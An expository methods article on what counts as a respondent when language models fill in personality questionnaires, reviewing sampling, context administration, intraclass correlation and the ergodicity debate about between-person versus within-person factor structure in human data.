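# Are repeated outputs of a language model different people? Within-person and between-person structure in factor analyses of language models

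## What is a respondent when a language model fills in a questionnaire?

Personality questionnaires ask people how well short statements describe them. Psychologists then use factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions to explain why answers to some statements are correlated. Researchers now apply the same procedure to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this field, which also covers values, moral judgement and reasoning. Factor analysis needs many respondents who have answered the same items, and it is unclear what counts as a respondent when a language model gives the answers.

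Suppose one language model's answers to a personality questionnaire fill a table with 1,000 rows and 50 columns, one column per item. In a human study, each row would be a person. For example, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared models with 1,015,342 people who had answered a 50-item questionnaire online. With one model, each row might come from asking the same questions again, telling the model to answer as a different character, or rewording the instructions. In a study of many models, each row could be a different model. Factor analysis software accepts all of these tables and returns results in the same format.

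Published studies differ in what they treat as a respondent. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, recruited 401 people and collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models to match them. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave every item to each of 25 models 30 times. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, identifies treating 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 independent participants as a threat to valid inference in this research.

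### How one model gives different answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ye and colleagues write this step as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ), where xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The function gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For an item with a scale from 1 to 5, the relevant probabilities are those of the five digits.

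Suppose that for the item "I worry about things" the model assigns probability 0.10 to the answer 3, 0.70 to 4 and 0.20 to 5. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so about seven runs in ten give a 4. The parameters, the prompt and the probabilities are the same in every run, so the answers differ only because of the random draw.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 the three values in the example become about 0.02, 0.91 and 0.07. At T = 0 the software takes the most probable token instead of drawing one. A random seed is the starting number for the random draws, and reusing it should reproduce them.

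Commercial systems do not always give the same answers at temperature zero. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2023 and 2024 a 120-item personality test three times at that setting. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score was the same all three times on only 87% of the items, and fixing the seed did not make such models consistent.

A model's repeated answers can also vary too little to analyse. Sühr and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 without assigning any character, and most items got the same answer every time. Peereboom and colleagues varied the temperature from one response to the next and still had to drop GPT-4-Turbo from their factor analysis, because its answers to some items never changed and a correlation can't be computed for an item that never varies. Contreras used newer models and items about chatbot behaviour, and found at least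 some variation on every item within every model at temperature 1. It is hard to tell from these studies whether the models or the items account for the difference.

### One conversation or many

Researchers can administer the items in two ways. In fresh-context administration, each item opens a new conversation, so no answer can influence another. In single-conversation administration, the model receives each item together with the earlier items and its own answers to them. Sandhan and colleagues write this as rₜ = f(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where rₜ is the answer to question qₜ and Hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier questions and answers.

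What a row of data represents depends on whether its answers come from the same conversation. If a researcher asks 50 items in 50 fresh conversations, with the same model and prompt throughout, the researcher joins the 50 answers into a row, but they share nothing that the answers in the other 999 rows lack. In a single conversation, the answers in a row share the text that has built up so far, so a 5 drawn by chance on the first item becomes part of the input for the second. Lin warns that consistency between such answers may come from continuing a text coherently, without any underlying trait.

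Sandhan and colleagues found that, across temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave identical scores on 41% of items in fresh contexts and on 72% when it could draw on the earlier exchange. Keeping the earlier exchange also changed the model's personality scores, so the two methods can produce different profiles as well as different estimates of their stability.

Studies present the questions in different ways. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which presents a software framework for such tests, follows the literature in asking each question in a separate, disconnected prompt. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how far personality scores shift with circumstances, gives the items one at a time and retains the history, but older exchanges count for less. Peereboom and colleagues put whole questionnaires into the prompt, which is a compressed way of asking all the questions in a single conversation.

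### From answers to factors

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between columns. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, and for each pair the software computes how closely the two answers rise and fall together from row to row. It then looks for a small number of unobserved variables, the factors, that would account for the pattern. With a single factor and standardised answers the model is

xᵢⱼ = λⱼηᵢ + εᵢⱼ

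where xᵢⱼ is the answer in row i to item j, ηᵢ is the position of row i on the factor, λⱼ is the loading of item j, and ε is whatever the factor leaves unexplained. If two items load 0.7 and 0.6 on the same factor and share nothing else, their correlation should be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Exploratory factor analysis estimates all the loadings freely. Confirmatory factor analysis fixes in advance which items belong to which factor and tests how well the resulting model reproduces the observed correlations.

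The best-known result of this kind in human research is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In large samples of people, items about being talkative or assertive correlate much more with one another than with items about worrying. A well-built inventory therefore yields five blocks of items, each loading mainly on its own factor. These factors describe how people differ from each other.

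Questionnaires normally include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts against the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give the pair "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", both of which measure neuroticism. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. A respondent with a response bias towards agreeing with anything will agree with both. Among 20,993 people, Meyer and colleagues found that average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait, as they should if people answer according to what the items say. Researchers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items before scoring, so a 2 on a five-point scale becomes a 4.

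Cronbach's alpha summarises how well the items of one scale hang together. In its standardised form it is

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ their average correlation after flipping. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, which most researchers would accept. Alpha rises with any shared influence on the items, and a response bias is one such influence if the scale has few reverse-keyed items. Nor does a high alpha imply the expected factors. When Sühr and colleagues had Llama 2 answer as 100 different characters, each in a single conversation, alpha averaged 0.94 across the five traits. The five-factor model scored 0.32 on a fit index where 0.95 is the usual threshold. People's answers to a comparable inventory also missed the threshold, at 0.71, but by much less.

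### Why one model supplies so many rows

Correlations are unreliable when a table has few rows. If two items are unrelated, chance alone typically produces a correlation of around 0.20 in either direction with 25 independent rows, and around 0.03 with 1,000. *LMLPA* (2024), a personality test adapted to language models, followed a textbook rule of thumb of five respondents per item. Its 44 items therefore required at least 220 rows, which the researchers obtained by giving GPT-4-Turbo 250 different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

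Distinct models are much scarcer than prompts. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, and Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, tested 50. These samples are large for this field but small for a factor analysis of a long questionnaire. One model can fill 1,000 rows without any recruitment, but those rows all depend on the same parameters, and the calculation about chance correlations was based on independent respondents.

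### Three levels of variation

The rows of a table can differ at the level of the run, the persona or the model. Reworded instructions belong at the persona level, because they also change the prompt while the model stays the same. The meanings of "within" and "between" depend on the level.

| Level | "Between" refers to differences between | "Within" refers to differences between | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
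| Run | runs of one model under one prompt | answers in the same run | Peereboom and colleagues: 401 runs per model, at varying temperatures |
| Persona | personas given to one model | runs under the same persona | *LMLPA*: 250 system prompts, one model |
| Model | models | runs, and personas, of the same model | Contreras: 25 models, 30 runs each |

When one model answers as two personas, a difference between the personas is also a difference within the model. Reported "between-respondent" variation is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies what counts as a respondent.

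The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how the variation divides. In the notation of the methodological article *Do We Overestimate the Within-Variability?*, an observation is the sum of a general mean, an effect of the individual and an effect of the occasion: yᵢⱼ = γ₀₀ + Uⱼ + uᵢⱼ. The ICC is the individuals' share of the total variance:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

Put models in the place of individuals and runs in the place of occasions, and take one item whose answers have a total variance of 0.80:

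- Between models 0.60, within models 0.20: ICC = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.
- Between models 0.08, within models 0.72: ICC = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10.

An unlabeled table of all the runs of all the models would show the same total variance with an ICC of 0.75 as with an ICC of 0.10. Its correlations would mostly reflect differences between models in the first case and differences between runs in the second. If the table comes from only one model, it contains no information about variation between models, however many rows it has.

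Contreras distinguished runs from models in his main factor analysis. He used 15 runs from each of the 25 models, or 375 rows, and weighted each row by 1/15 so that the models counted as 25 respondents. Few tables make this distinction, and researchers disagree over whether runs of one model resemble a population or a single individual.

Suppose the table of 1,000 rows yields a factor on which items about being talkative and items about being cheerful load together. What this factor describes depends on what the rows represent. If the rows are runs, one model's answers to the two sets of items go up and down together from one sample to the next. If the rows are personas, the model makes its talkative characters cheerful as well. If the rows are different models, those that score higher on talkativeness also score higher on cheerfulness. Any one of these can be true while the other two are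 false. Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models, when they asked whether dimensions found by comparing many people also describe how one person varies from day to day. They discuss this question under the name of ergodicity.

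## When does structure found between people hold within one person?

Suppose a study questions 1,000 people once each and finds that talkative people also tend to be cheerful. Because the data don't track anyone from day to day, they can't show whether a person who talks more than usual on a given day also feels more cheerful than usual. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether they should study differences between people or changes within each person. They also have a mathematical account of when findings about one hold for the other.

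### Nomothetic and idiographic aims

In 1894 the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband coined the terms "nomothetic", for sciences that look for general laws, and "idiographic", for sciences that try to understand particular things, such as a single historical event. *Beyond Nomothetics and Idiographics*, by Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues, traces how the meanings shifted when psychologists adopted the words. In 1911 William Stern used "nomothetic" for the study of how attributes vary and correlate across many people, and "idiographic" for the study of particular individuals. Gordon Allport, who popularised the terms in English, mostly followed Stern but sometimes used "nomothetic" for what is common to every individual. Psychologists now mostly call research nomothetic if it seeks regularities across individuals, and idiographic if it describes how one individual is organised.

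"Regularities across individuals" is still ambiguous, because it covers both claims about every person and claims about a population. A single exception refutes the claim that everyone is more cheerful on days when they talk more, but talkative people can be more cheerful on average despite thousands of exceptions. Phan and colleagues point out that both claims count as nomothetic in Windelband's sense, although they need different evidence. Testing the claim about everyone requires following individuals over time and checking each one. A questionnaire that a large sample fills in once can only test the claim about the population.

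### The data box

In 1946 the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed a chart of all the relationships psychologists could study. Voelkle, Brose and colleagues (2014), in *Toward a Unified Framework for the Study of Between-Person and Within-Person Structures*, describe it as a cube of data, with persons, variables and occasions along its three edges. If 1,000 people answer the same 50 items every evening for 100 days, the cube contains five million answers.

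Ordinary factor analysis works on a flat table, so the researcher has to take a slice of the cube:

- **R-technique** keeps one evening and all the people. The table has 1,000 rows, one per person, and the factors describe how people differ from each other that evening.
- **P-technique** keeps one person and all the evenings. The table has 100 rows, one per evening, and the factors describe how that person varies over time.

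Both tables have the same 50 columns. Cattell's scheme allows four other ways to slice the data, such as correlating people with each other across occasions, but researchers rarely use them. Voelkle and colleagues estimate that R-technique and other analyses of the same slice make up 90% of empirical research in psychology.

Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman explained the correlations between different mental tests by a general "mental energy". If people with more of this energy do better on numerical, verbal and figural tests, we might expect each person to do better on all three on days when they have more of it. On Spearman's hypothesis, the 100 possible R-technique tables and 1,000 possible P-technique tables in the example cube should all show the same factor.

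### Molenaar's argument

Peter Molenaar argued in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) that psychologists have no general justification for this expectation. He borrowed the concept of ergodicity from physics. A physicist who wants to know how a particle behaves on average over a long time may sometimes average over many particles at one instant instead. The ergodic theorems give the conditions under which this substitution works. Applied to questionnaires, the argument goes as follows:

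1. Each person has a series of answers over time, and a population is a collection of such series.
2. R-technique describes how the series differ from one another at one moment. P-technique describes how one series varies along its length.
3. The process is ergodic if the two descriptions coincide, for every person and every moment, once there are enough people and enough occasions.
4. For normally distributed answers, this requires homogeneity and stationarity. Homogeneity means that every person follows the same statistical model with the same parameters. Stationarity means that a person's means, variances and covariances do not change over time.
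5. People differ from each other, and they also learn, develop and age. Psychological processes therefore hardly ever meet both conditions.
6. Without ergodicity, a researcher cannot assume that a result from R-technique describes any particular person.

Voelkle and colleagues put the requirement in symbols. Let μₜ and Σₜ be the averages and the covariance matrix of the items across people on occasion t, and let μᵢ and Σᵢ be the same quantities across occasions for person i. A covariance is a correlation before the software standardises the items. The two structures are equivalent if

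μᵢ = μₜ and Σᵢ = Σₜ for every person i and every occasion t.

Factor analysis works from covariances or correlations, so it yields the same factors between people and within one person when the between-person and within-person matrices are equal. This equality requires both homogeneity and stationarity.

Homogeneity fails when an item works differently for different people. Voelkle and colleagues imagine a researcher who measures anxiety by reported nervousness, trembling and sweating. In most people all three increase together, but trembling is not a sign of anxiety in a patient with Parkinson's disease, so a factor model that fits the sample does not fit that patient.

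It can also fail when everyone reacts in the same way. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give the example of a researcher who asks people every evening how much they drank and how anxious they feel. Each person is less anxious after a drink, and by the same amount. Yet when the researcher surveys a large sample on a single evening, those who drank more are more anxious. The people respond to alcohol in the same way but differ in their average drinking and anxiety, and homogeneity requires equal averages too.

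Without stationarity, structure found between people may not hold within one person, even if people are otherwise identical. Suppose all the pupils in a mathematics class become more skilled and less frustrated at exactly the same rate during a term. For any one pupil, skill and frustration are negatively correlated over the term. But on any single day, the shared trend has moved every pupil by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the correlation across the class. A researcher who tested the class once could find no correlation.

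Ergodicity is a strict requirement. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009) give the example that if 20% of people have an IQ above 115, ergodicity would require every person to score above 115 on 20% of occasions, which is absurd. Any test that picks up stable differences between people, as personality tests are meant to, therefore produces scores that are not ergodic. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues recommend assuming by default that ergodicity does not hold.

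### What the argument leaves open

Ergodicity requires every mean, variance and covariance to match, so we can infer little from its failure about how far the within-person and between-person structures differ. If two people differ in average cheerfulness, ergodicity fails, even though their items may have identical correlations and the same factor loadings.

The ergodic theorems also do not invalidate results about populations. R-technique is the right tool for an admissions officer who wants to know which applicants are likely to do well, because that question is about differences between people. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the result as a description of what goes on within one applicant.

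The two structures may still be related. Voelkle and colleagues suggest that some sources of variation may affect both structures and others only one. They propose testing for "conditional equivalence" by comparing the structures after accounting for trends over time or differences between groups. In the anxiety example, the structures might match after accounting for the patient with Parkinson's disease and for hot days, when people sweat because of the heat.

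Molenaar and Campbell (2009), in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, write that analyses between people apply to individuals only on rare occasions. The theorems give the conditions for this but not how often those conditions are met. Estimating that requires data from people followed over time, and the answer depends on how closely the between-person and within-person structures must match.

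### How correlations from two levels combine

When a table contains many people and many occasions, its covariances mix both kinds of variation in a precise way. The law of total covariance states that, for two items X and Y,

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | person)] + Cov(E[X | person], E[Y | person])

The left side is the covariance in the pooled table. The first term on the right is the average covariance within persons, and the second is the covariance of people's averages across people.

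To see why, suppose a person's cheerfulness averages 4, the population average is 3, and the person answers 5 one evening. The answer is 2 points above the population average. One point is there because this person is usually more cheerful than average, and the other because the evening was better than usual for them. Every answer to every item can be divided this way, although the software doesn't do so. The covariance of two items is the average product of their deviations from their population averages. Because each person's evening deviations average zero, the products of one item's person part and the other item's evening part cancel out. This leaves only the two terms in the formula.

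Consider two items with a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 within each person. The averages of different people have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3.2. The variances and covariances add up, and dividing each covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

| Source of variation | Variance of each item | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within persons | 1 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
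| Between persons' averages | 4 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| Pooled table | 5 | 2.7 | 0.54 |

For each person in the table, one item tends to go down when the other goes up. A researcher who saw only the pooled correlation of 0.54 might well put the two items on the same scale. Collecting more rows wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it would only make the estimate of 0.54 more precise.

The intraclass correlation of each item here is 4/5, or 0.8. When both items have the same ICC, the pooled correlation is a weighted average:

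r(pooled) = ICC × r(between) + (1 − ICC) × r(within)

In the example, the pooled correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.54. With the same correlations at each level, it would be −0.37 if the ICC were 0.1 and zero if the ICC were about 0.38. Two studies of the same items could therefore find pooled correlations of opposite sign just because one sampled a more varied group of people.

R-technique has the same mixture, because a person's answers on a single evening reflect both their usual level and that evening's deviation from it. In the example, a survey of many people on one evening would also yield a correlation of 0.54, not the 0.80 that holds between people's usual levels. Averaging ten independent evenings per person before computing the correlation would yield 0.77. "Between-person correlation" can mean any of these figures, so it matters how many occasions each row of data represents.

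The methodologist Ellen Hamaker has used a more familiar example, typing. The statistics tutorial *Accounting for Within- AND Between-Subject Effects* presents a version that records five typists' speed in words per minute and errors per 100 words. Faster typists usually make fewer errors because they are more skilled, but each typist makes more errors when typing faster. So a slow typist who relied on the correlation across typists and sped up to reduce errors would make more of them.

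### Which results carry over without ergodicity

Full ergodicity is more than a researcher needs in order to learn about one person's factors from a population. Suppose each person's answers follow a one-factor model over time:

yᵢⱼₜ = νᵢⱼ + λᵢⱼηᵢₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

Unlike in the usual one-factor model, the answer y and the factor η also depend on the occasion t, and the loading λᵢⱼ can differ from person to person. The new term νᵢⱼ is the person's baseline, the expected answer when the factor is zero.

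Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues distinguish local homogeneity from measurement invariance. Local homogeneity requires everyone to have the same factor model with the same loadings. Measurement invariance also requires everyone to have the same baselines, so people's average answers differ only because their average positions on the factor differ.

If both requirements hold, the loadings are the same at both levels. For example, if two items have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, a one-unit rise in a person's factor from one day to the next raises their expected answers by 0.7 and 0.6. When one person's average position on the factor is one unit higher than another's, their average answers are higher by the same amounts. The covariance at each level is 0.42 times the variance of the factor at that level, so it must have the same sign at both. The two items in the worked example have a negative covariance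 within persons and a positive one between them, so with one common factor, at least one of the requirements must fail.

Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues set out what a researcher should expect in each situation:

| What holds | What carries over from the population to a person |
|---|---|
| Ergodicity | All the results |
| Same loadings and same baselines, but no ergodicity | The number of factors and the loadings, but not the averages and variances of the factors |
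| Same loadings, different baselines | Ordinarily neither the number of factors nor the loadings, though they could match by accident |
| Different factor models for different people | The results cannot apply to people in general |

They offer the second row as a conjecture based on earlier work, not as a proof. In the third row, although everyone has the same factor model, that model doesn't restrict how people's baselines differ. Hamaker and colleagues showed in 2007 that choosing suitable averages for each person can produce an arbitrarily complicated structure between people, even if a single factor accounts for everyone's changes over time.

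Equal loadings and equal baselines are therefore the important conditions for generalising from a personality questionnaire. Stable differences in extraversion between people violate ergodicity but do not by themselves violate either condition.

### Differences in loadings that factor analysis does not detect

A factor model can fit well even when people have different loadings, so a good fit does not show that everyone shares the same structure. Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade showed this with a simulation in *The relationship between the structure of interindividual and intraindividual variability* (2003). They found that factor analysis of differences between people can give results unrelated to the structure within any of the people in the sample.

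Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues describe such a simulation by these three researchers, who gave each simulated person a separate factor model with one to four factors. The loadings and error variances also differed from person to person. The researchers then analysed the differences between the simulated people in the usual way. A one-factor model fitted well, although most of the people did not have one factor. Even for those who did, the population loadings did not match their own.

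In a further simulation, Molenaar estimated people's positions on the factor twice, once from the population model and once from each person's own series. The correlations between the two sets of estimates were low, and some were negative. A clinician using the population model could therefore conclude that a patient was improving when estimates from the patient's own model showed the opposite.

Some arithmetic helps to explain the good fit. Suppose a factor has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and half the people have a loading of 1.0 on item A while the other half have 0.2. The same is true of item B, and a person's loading on A is unrelated to his or her loading on B. This makes four groups of equal size:

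| Loading on A | Loading on B | Covariance of A and B in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The average covariance is 0.36, which is what a factor model predicts if everyone has a loading of 0.6 on both items, although nobody in the sample does. With ten items of this kind, every pair has a covariance of 0.36, so a one-factor model reproduces all the covariances perfectly. The differences in loadings add 0.16 to the variance of each item, but in the model this is included in the unexplained variance, along with ordinary error.

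Additional factors can disappear in the same way. If an item's loading on a second factor is positive for as many people as it is negative, and is independent of the loadings of other items, its contributions to the covariances cancel out. Another cause, according to Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, is that differences in people's average answers also contribute to the covariances and may follow a simple pattern of their own.

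The cancellation depends on the loadings varying independently of each other and of people's positions on the factor. If people with a high loading on one item also tended to have high loadings on certain others, the covariances would change and the model might fit worse. Researchers cannot know in advance whether their data meet this condition. Kelderman and Molenaar (2007) found that the standard likelihood-ratio test, which compares the model with the observed data, has little power to detect differences in loadings. Standard factor analysis uses only averages and covariances, whereas in the example above the differences would show mainly in the shape of the distributions, such as an excess of extreme answers.

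So a factor model can fit a population well whether individuals' loadings are identical or very different. Researchers have to look at individuals to find out whether the loadings differ.

One reason to expect differences is that people understand words differently. Nesselroade and Molenaar (2022), in *On Standardized Measurement in Behavioral Science*, note that when two people call themselves "anxious", one may mean worried and the other eager. The item would load on a worry factor for the first person and perhaps not at all for the second, even though both could have the same underlying tendency to worry. Nesselroade and Molenaar therefore recommend an "idiographic filter", in which the loadings may vary from person to person but the relations among the factors must stay the same.

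On this view, people with different loadings may still have the same trait. But the proposal also makes it harder to show that they do. If the items can relate to the factor differently in each person, much of the evidence that it is the same factor has to come from its relations to other factors. Nesselroade and Molenaar maintain that researchers can test statistically whether these relations are the same across people, and reject the model if they aren't.

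### Does a factor have to exist within a person?

Psychologists commonly treat a factor as something inside people that causes their behaviour, as when they write that extraversion makes a person go to parties. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that factor analysis of differences between people does not support such statements, because a model of those differences does not describe a cause operating within each person. They accept that factors and other latent variables (unobserved variables in a statistical model) can be real and can be causes.

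Their argument starts from an ambiguity about probability. Suppose someone with John's level of intelligence has a 0.70 probability of answering a test item correctly. This could mean that John himself would get it right 70% of the time if he faced it repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts. Or it could mean that 70% of people at John's level always get it right and the other 30% never do. If each person answers once, both interpretations lead to the same expected results. Telling them apart would require erasing John's memory between attempts, which nobody can do.

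A cause has to vary together with its effect. In a standard factor model of people who answer once, each person has one fixed position on the factor. Differences in position can therefore explain why people answer differently from one another, but not why a single person's answers would vary.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that the counterfactual "if Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" only compares Einstein with somebody else, because the evidence for it is that less intelligent people score lower than he does. Height is different. Einstein in platform shoes can reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person can, so changing his height has the same effect as replacing him with someone taller. Researchers would have to demonstrate a similar equivalence for intelligence or extraversion. The equivalence is not an assumption of the factor model, and no number of replications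 between people would establish it.

They also describe Einstein solving an item. He sees the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. A full account would mention perception, working memory and insight, but "general intelligence" would not carry out any of the steps. Two people with the same overall score may also fail the same item for different reasons. One may lose track of the pattern while the other can't rotate a shape in his mind, so the same position on the factor can correspond to different processes.

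Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a latent variable may relate to individuals:

- **Locally homogeneous:** the same dimension describes differences between people and changes within each of them. Mood and arousal are candidates.
- **Locally heterogeneous:** the dimension is clear between people, but individuals have different structures. Distress might have one dimension in some people and several in others.
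- **Locally irrelevant:** the variable distinguishes people but hardly changes within any of them. A highly stable trait would be like this.

P-technique cannot detect a stable trait. If people's extraversion never changes, each person's answers vary from day to day mostly because of error, and the items will be almost uncorrelated over time. P-technique would then find no extraversion factor in anyone. Extraversion could still be a real and lasting difference between people, so the missing factor would not be evidence against it.

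The philosophical part of the argument remains in dispute. Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits the objection with showing how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. The two sides partly agree, because Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden had already accepted that differences between people must arise from processes within individuals. They claim that these processes need not be the same in everyone, and that none has to resemble the factor.

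## How often do the two structures agree in human data?

To compare the two structures, researchers must ask many people the same questions many times, then correlate the answers across people and within each person. Smartphones have made such data easier to collect. The results so far are mixed.

### Daily ratings on the Big Five

In an early test published in 1998, Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf had 22 people rate themselves daily for 90 days on 30 adjectives, six for each of the Big Five. Each person's ratings therefore formed a P-technique table with 90 rows and 30 columns.

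Molenaar and Campbell factor-analysed daily Big Five ratings one person at a time and found that the number of factors differed between people. The Big Five therefore cannot fully describe the daily variation of all these people, because that would require five factors in each person, with the usual adjectives on each factor. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* cites their finding as evidence against ergodicity.

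Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Thirty items give 435 correlations, and with 90 rows, unrelated items typically correlate at around 0.11, positively or negatively. The figure is higher if moods carry over from one day to the next. So the number of factors found would vary somewhat even if everyone had the same structure. Simulating 22 people with identical factors would show how much variation to expect by chance.

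Researchers have also compared the two structures for mental abilities, where Spearman expected one "mental energy" to explain the correlations. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020) analyzed data from people who did a set of cognitive tasks daily for about half a year. The within-person structures varied from person to person and did not match the between-person structure. According to the study, daily changes in a person's performance reflect short-term processes, whereas differences between people have built up over a much longer history with many more kinds of task.

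*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* explains that the two levels can also differ when two activities depend on the same resource. People with more free time can do more running and more piano practice, so the two go together across people. But on any one evening, an hour spent running leaves an hour less for the piano. Height and weight, by contrast, are positively correlated at both levels, because taller people tend to be heavier and a growing child gains weight.

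### Correlations in six datasets

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared the two levels in six existing datasets:

1. 78 people, some with anxiety or depression, who answered surveys four times a day for 30 days.
2. 69 people in a sleep laboratory, some with post-traumatic stress or panic disorder. The data were their heart rate and their respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the variation in heart rate with breathing.
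3. 83 people with personality disorders, who answered once a day.
4. 63 people with depression, who answered ten times a day for six days before a drug trial.
5. 64 people in a trial of mindfulness therapy, who followed the same schedule before treatment.
6. 535 members of the Dutch public, who kept a diary three times a day for 30 days.

The last four datasets measured positive affect (feelings such as enthusiasm) and negative affect (feelings such as nervousness), though with different items.

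The method used each answer twice. In the first dataset, correlating two variables across one person's series of about 130 answers gave a within-person correlation, and doing this for everyone gave 78 of them. Fisher and colleagues then took one answer from each person to make a cross-section, as if they had surveyed 78 people once. They built 78 such cross-sections and computed the same correlation in each. This allowed them to compare the average and the spread of the two sets of correlations:

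| Variables (dataset) | Within persons: average (SD) | Between persons: average (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure (1) | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry (1) | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Fear and avoidance (1) | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Heart rate and sinus arrhythmia (2) | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| Positive and negative affect (3) | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
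| Positive and negative affect (4) | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| Positive and negative affect (5) | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Low-arousal positive and negative affect (6) | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| High-arousal positive and negative affect (6) | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

Fisher and colleagues count four of the nine comparisons as agreeing on average: positive and negative affect in datasets 3, 4 and 5, and the high-arousal version in dataset 6. The heart measures also look close, but the gap between the levels grew from 0.04 to 0.21 when the researchers removed the influence of earlier measurements on later ones. None of the nine averages changes sign between levels, so the reversed correlation in the typing example is not typical of these data.

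The gaps in the first dataset are probably larger than they appear in the table, because cross-sectional correlations mix within-person and between-person variation. For example, if 60% of the variance in depressed mood and in worry lay between people, a within-person correlation of 0.40 and a cross-sectional correlation of 0.71 would imply a correlation of about 0.92 between people's usual levels of the two.

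Averages of single variables agreed much better than correlations did. For 14 of the 15 variables, the within-person and between-person averages were statistically equivalent and within 7% of each other. But this is weak evidence of ergodicity, because both averages came from largely the same answers, and in a complete table the average of the row averages always equals the average of the column averages. Ergodicity requires each person's average to match the population's, which this comparison does not test.

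### How large is the gap in variance?

Correlations varied much more from person to person than from one cross-section to the next. Their standard deviation was 2.09 to 4 times as large across people, and 2.84 times on average. Fisher and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a variance two to four times larger, but the figures are ratios of standard deviations, so the variance was about 4 to 16 times as large.

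This ratio is a poor measure of how far the two structures differ. The spread across people measures how much individuals' correlations differ, while the spread across cross-sections measures how precisely a sample of that size estimates a single group correlation. With 78 people and a true correlation of 0.75, sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.05 across cross-sections, and the observed figure was 0.07. Surveying more people would normally reduce this spread and so increase the ratio, even if no individual changed.

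The same problem affects the comparison of single variables, where the reported standard deviations were 3.79 to 13.20 times larger within persons than between them. In dataset 3, positive affect on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.74 within persons and 0.08 between them. It is unlikely that 83 people with personality disorders differed so little in positive affect. The expected standard error of the mean for 83 people is also 0.08, which is 0.74 divided by the square root of 83.

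Sampling error can also account for the spread in the heart data. When Fisher and colleagues used 900 cross-sections of the 69 people instead of 69 cross-sections, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.09, close to the value of about 0.10 expected from sampling error. The group correlation may also have changed over time. *REPLY TO HAMAKER AND RYAN* (Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia) refers to "temporal instability" in the cross-sectional estimates.

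Even without the ratio, there is good evidence that people differ in how their symptoms correlate. The correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure had a standard deviation of 0.23 across people, whereas sampling error alone would produce roughly 0.07 with about 130 answers per person. The standard deviation was still 0.22 after the researchers removed the influence of earlier answers. Individual correlations between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. Fear and avoidance were uncorrelated in some people and negatively correlated in a few, meaning that those few avoided less when they were more afraid.

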